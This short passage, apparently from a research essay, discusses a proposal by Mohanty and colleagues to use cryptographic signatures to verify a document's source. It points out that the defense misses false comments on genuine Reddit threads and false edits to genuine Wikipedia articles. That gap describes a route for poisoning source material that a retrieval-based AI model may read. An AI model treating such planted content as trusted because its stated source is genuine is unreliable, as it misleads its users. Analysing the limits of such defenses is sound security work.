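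Mohanty and colleagues suggest using cryptographic signatures to stop attackers from faking a document's source. A signature could expose a page falsely attributed to a newspaper, but it wouldn't expose a false comment on a genuine Reddit thread or a false edit to a genuine Wikipedia article, because the stated source would be correct.
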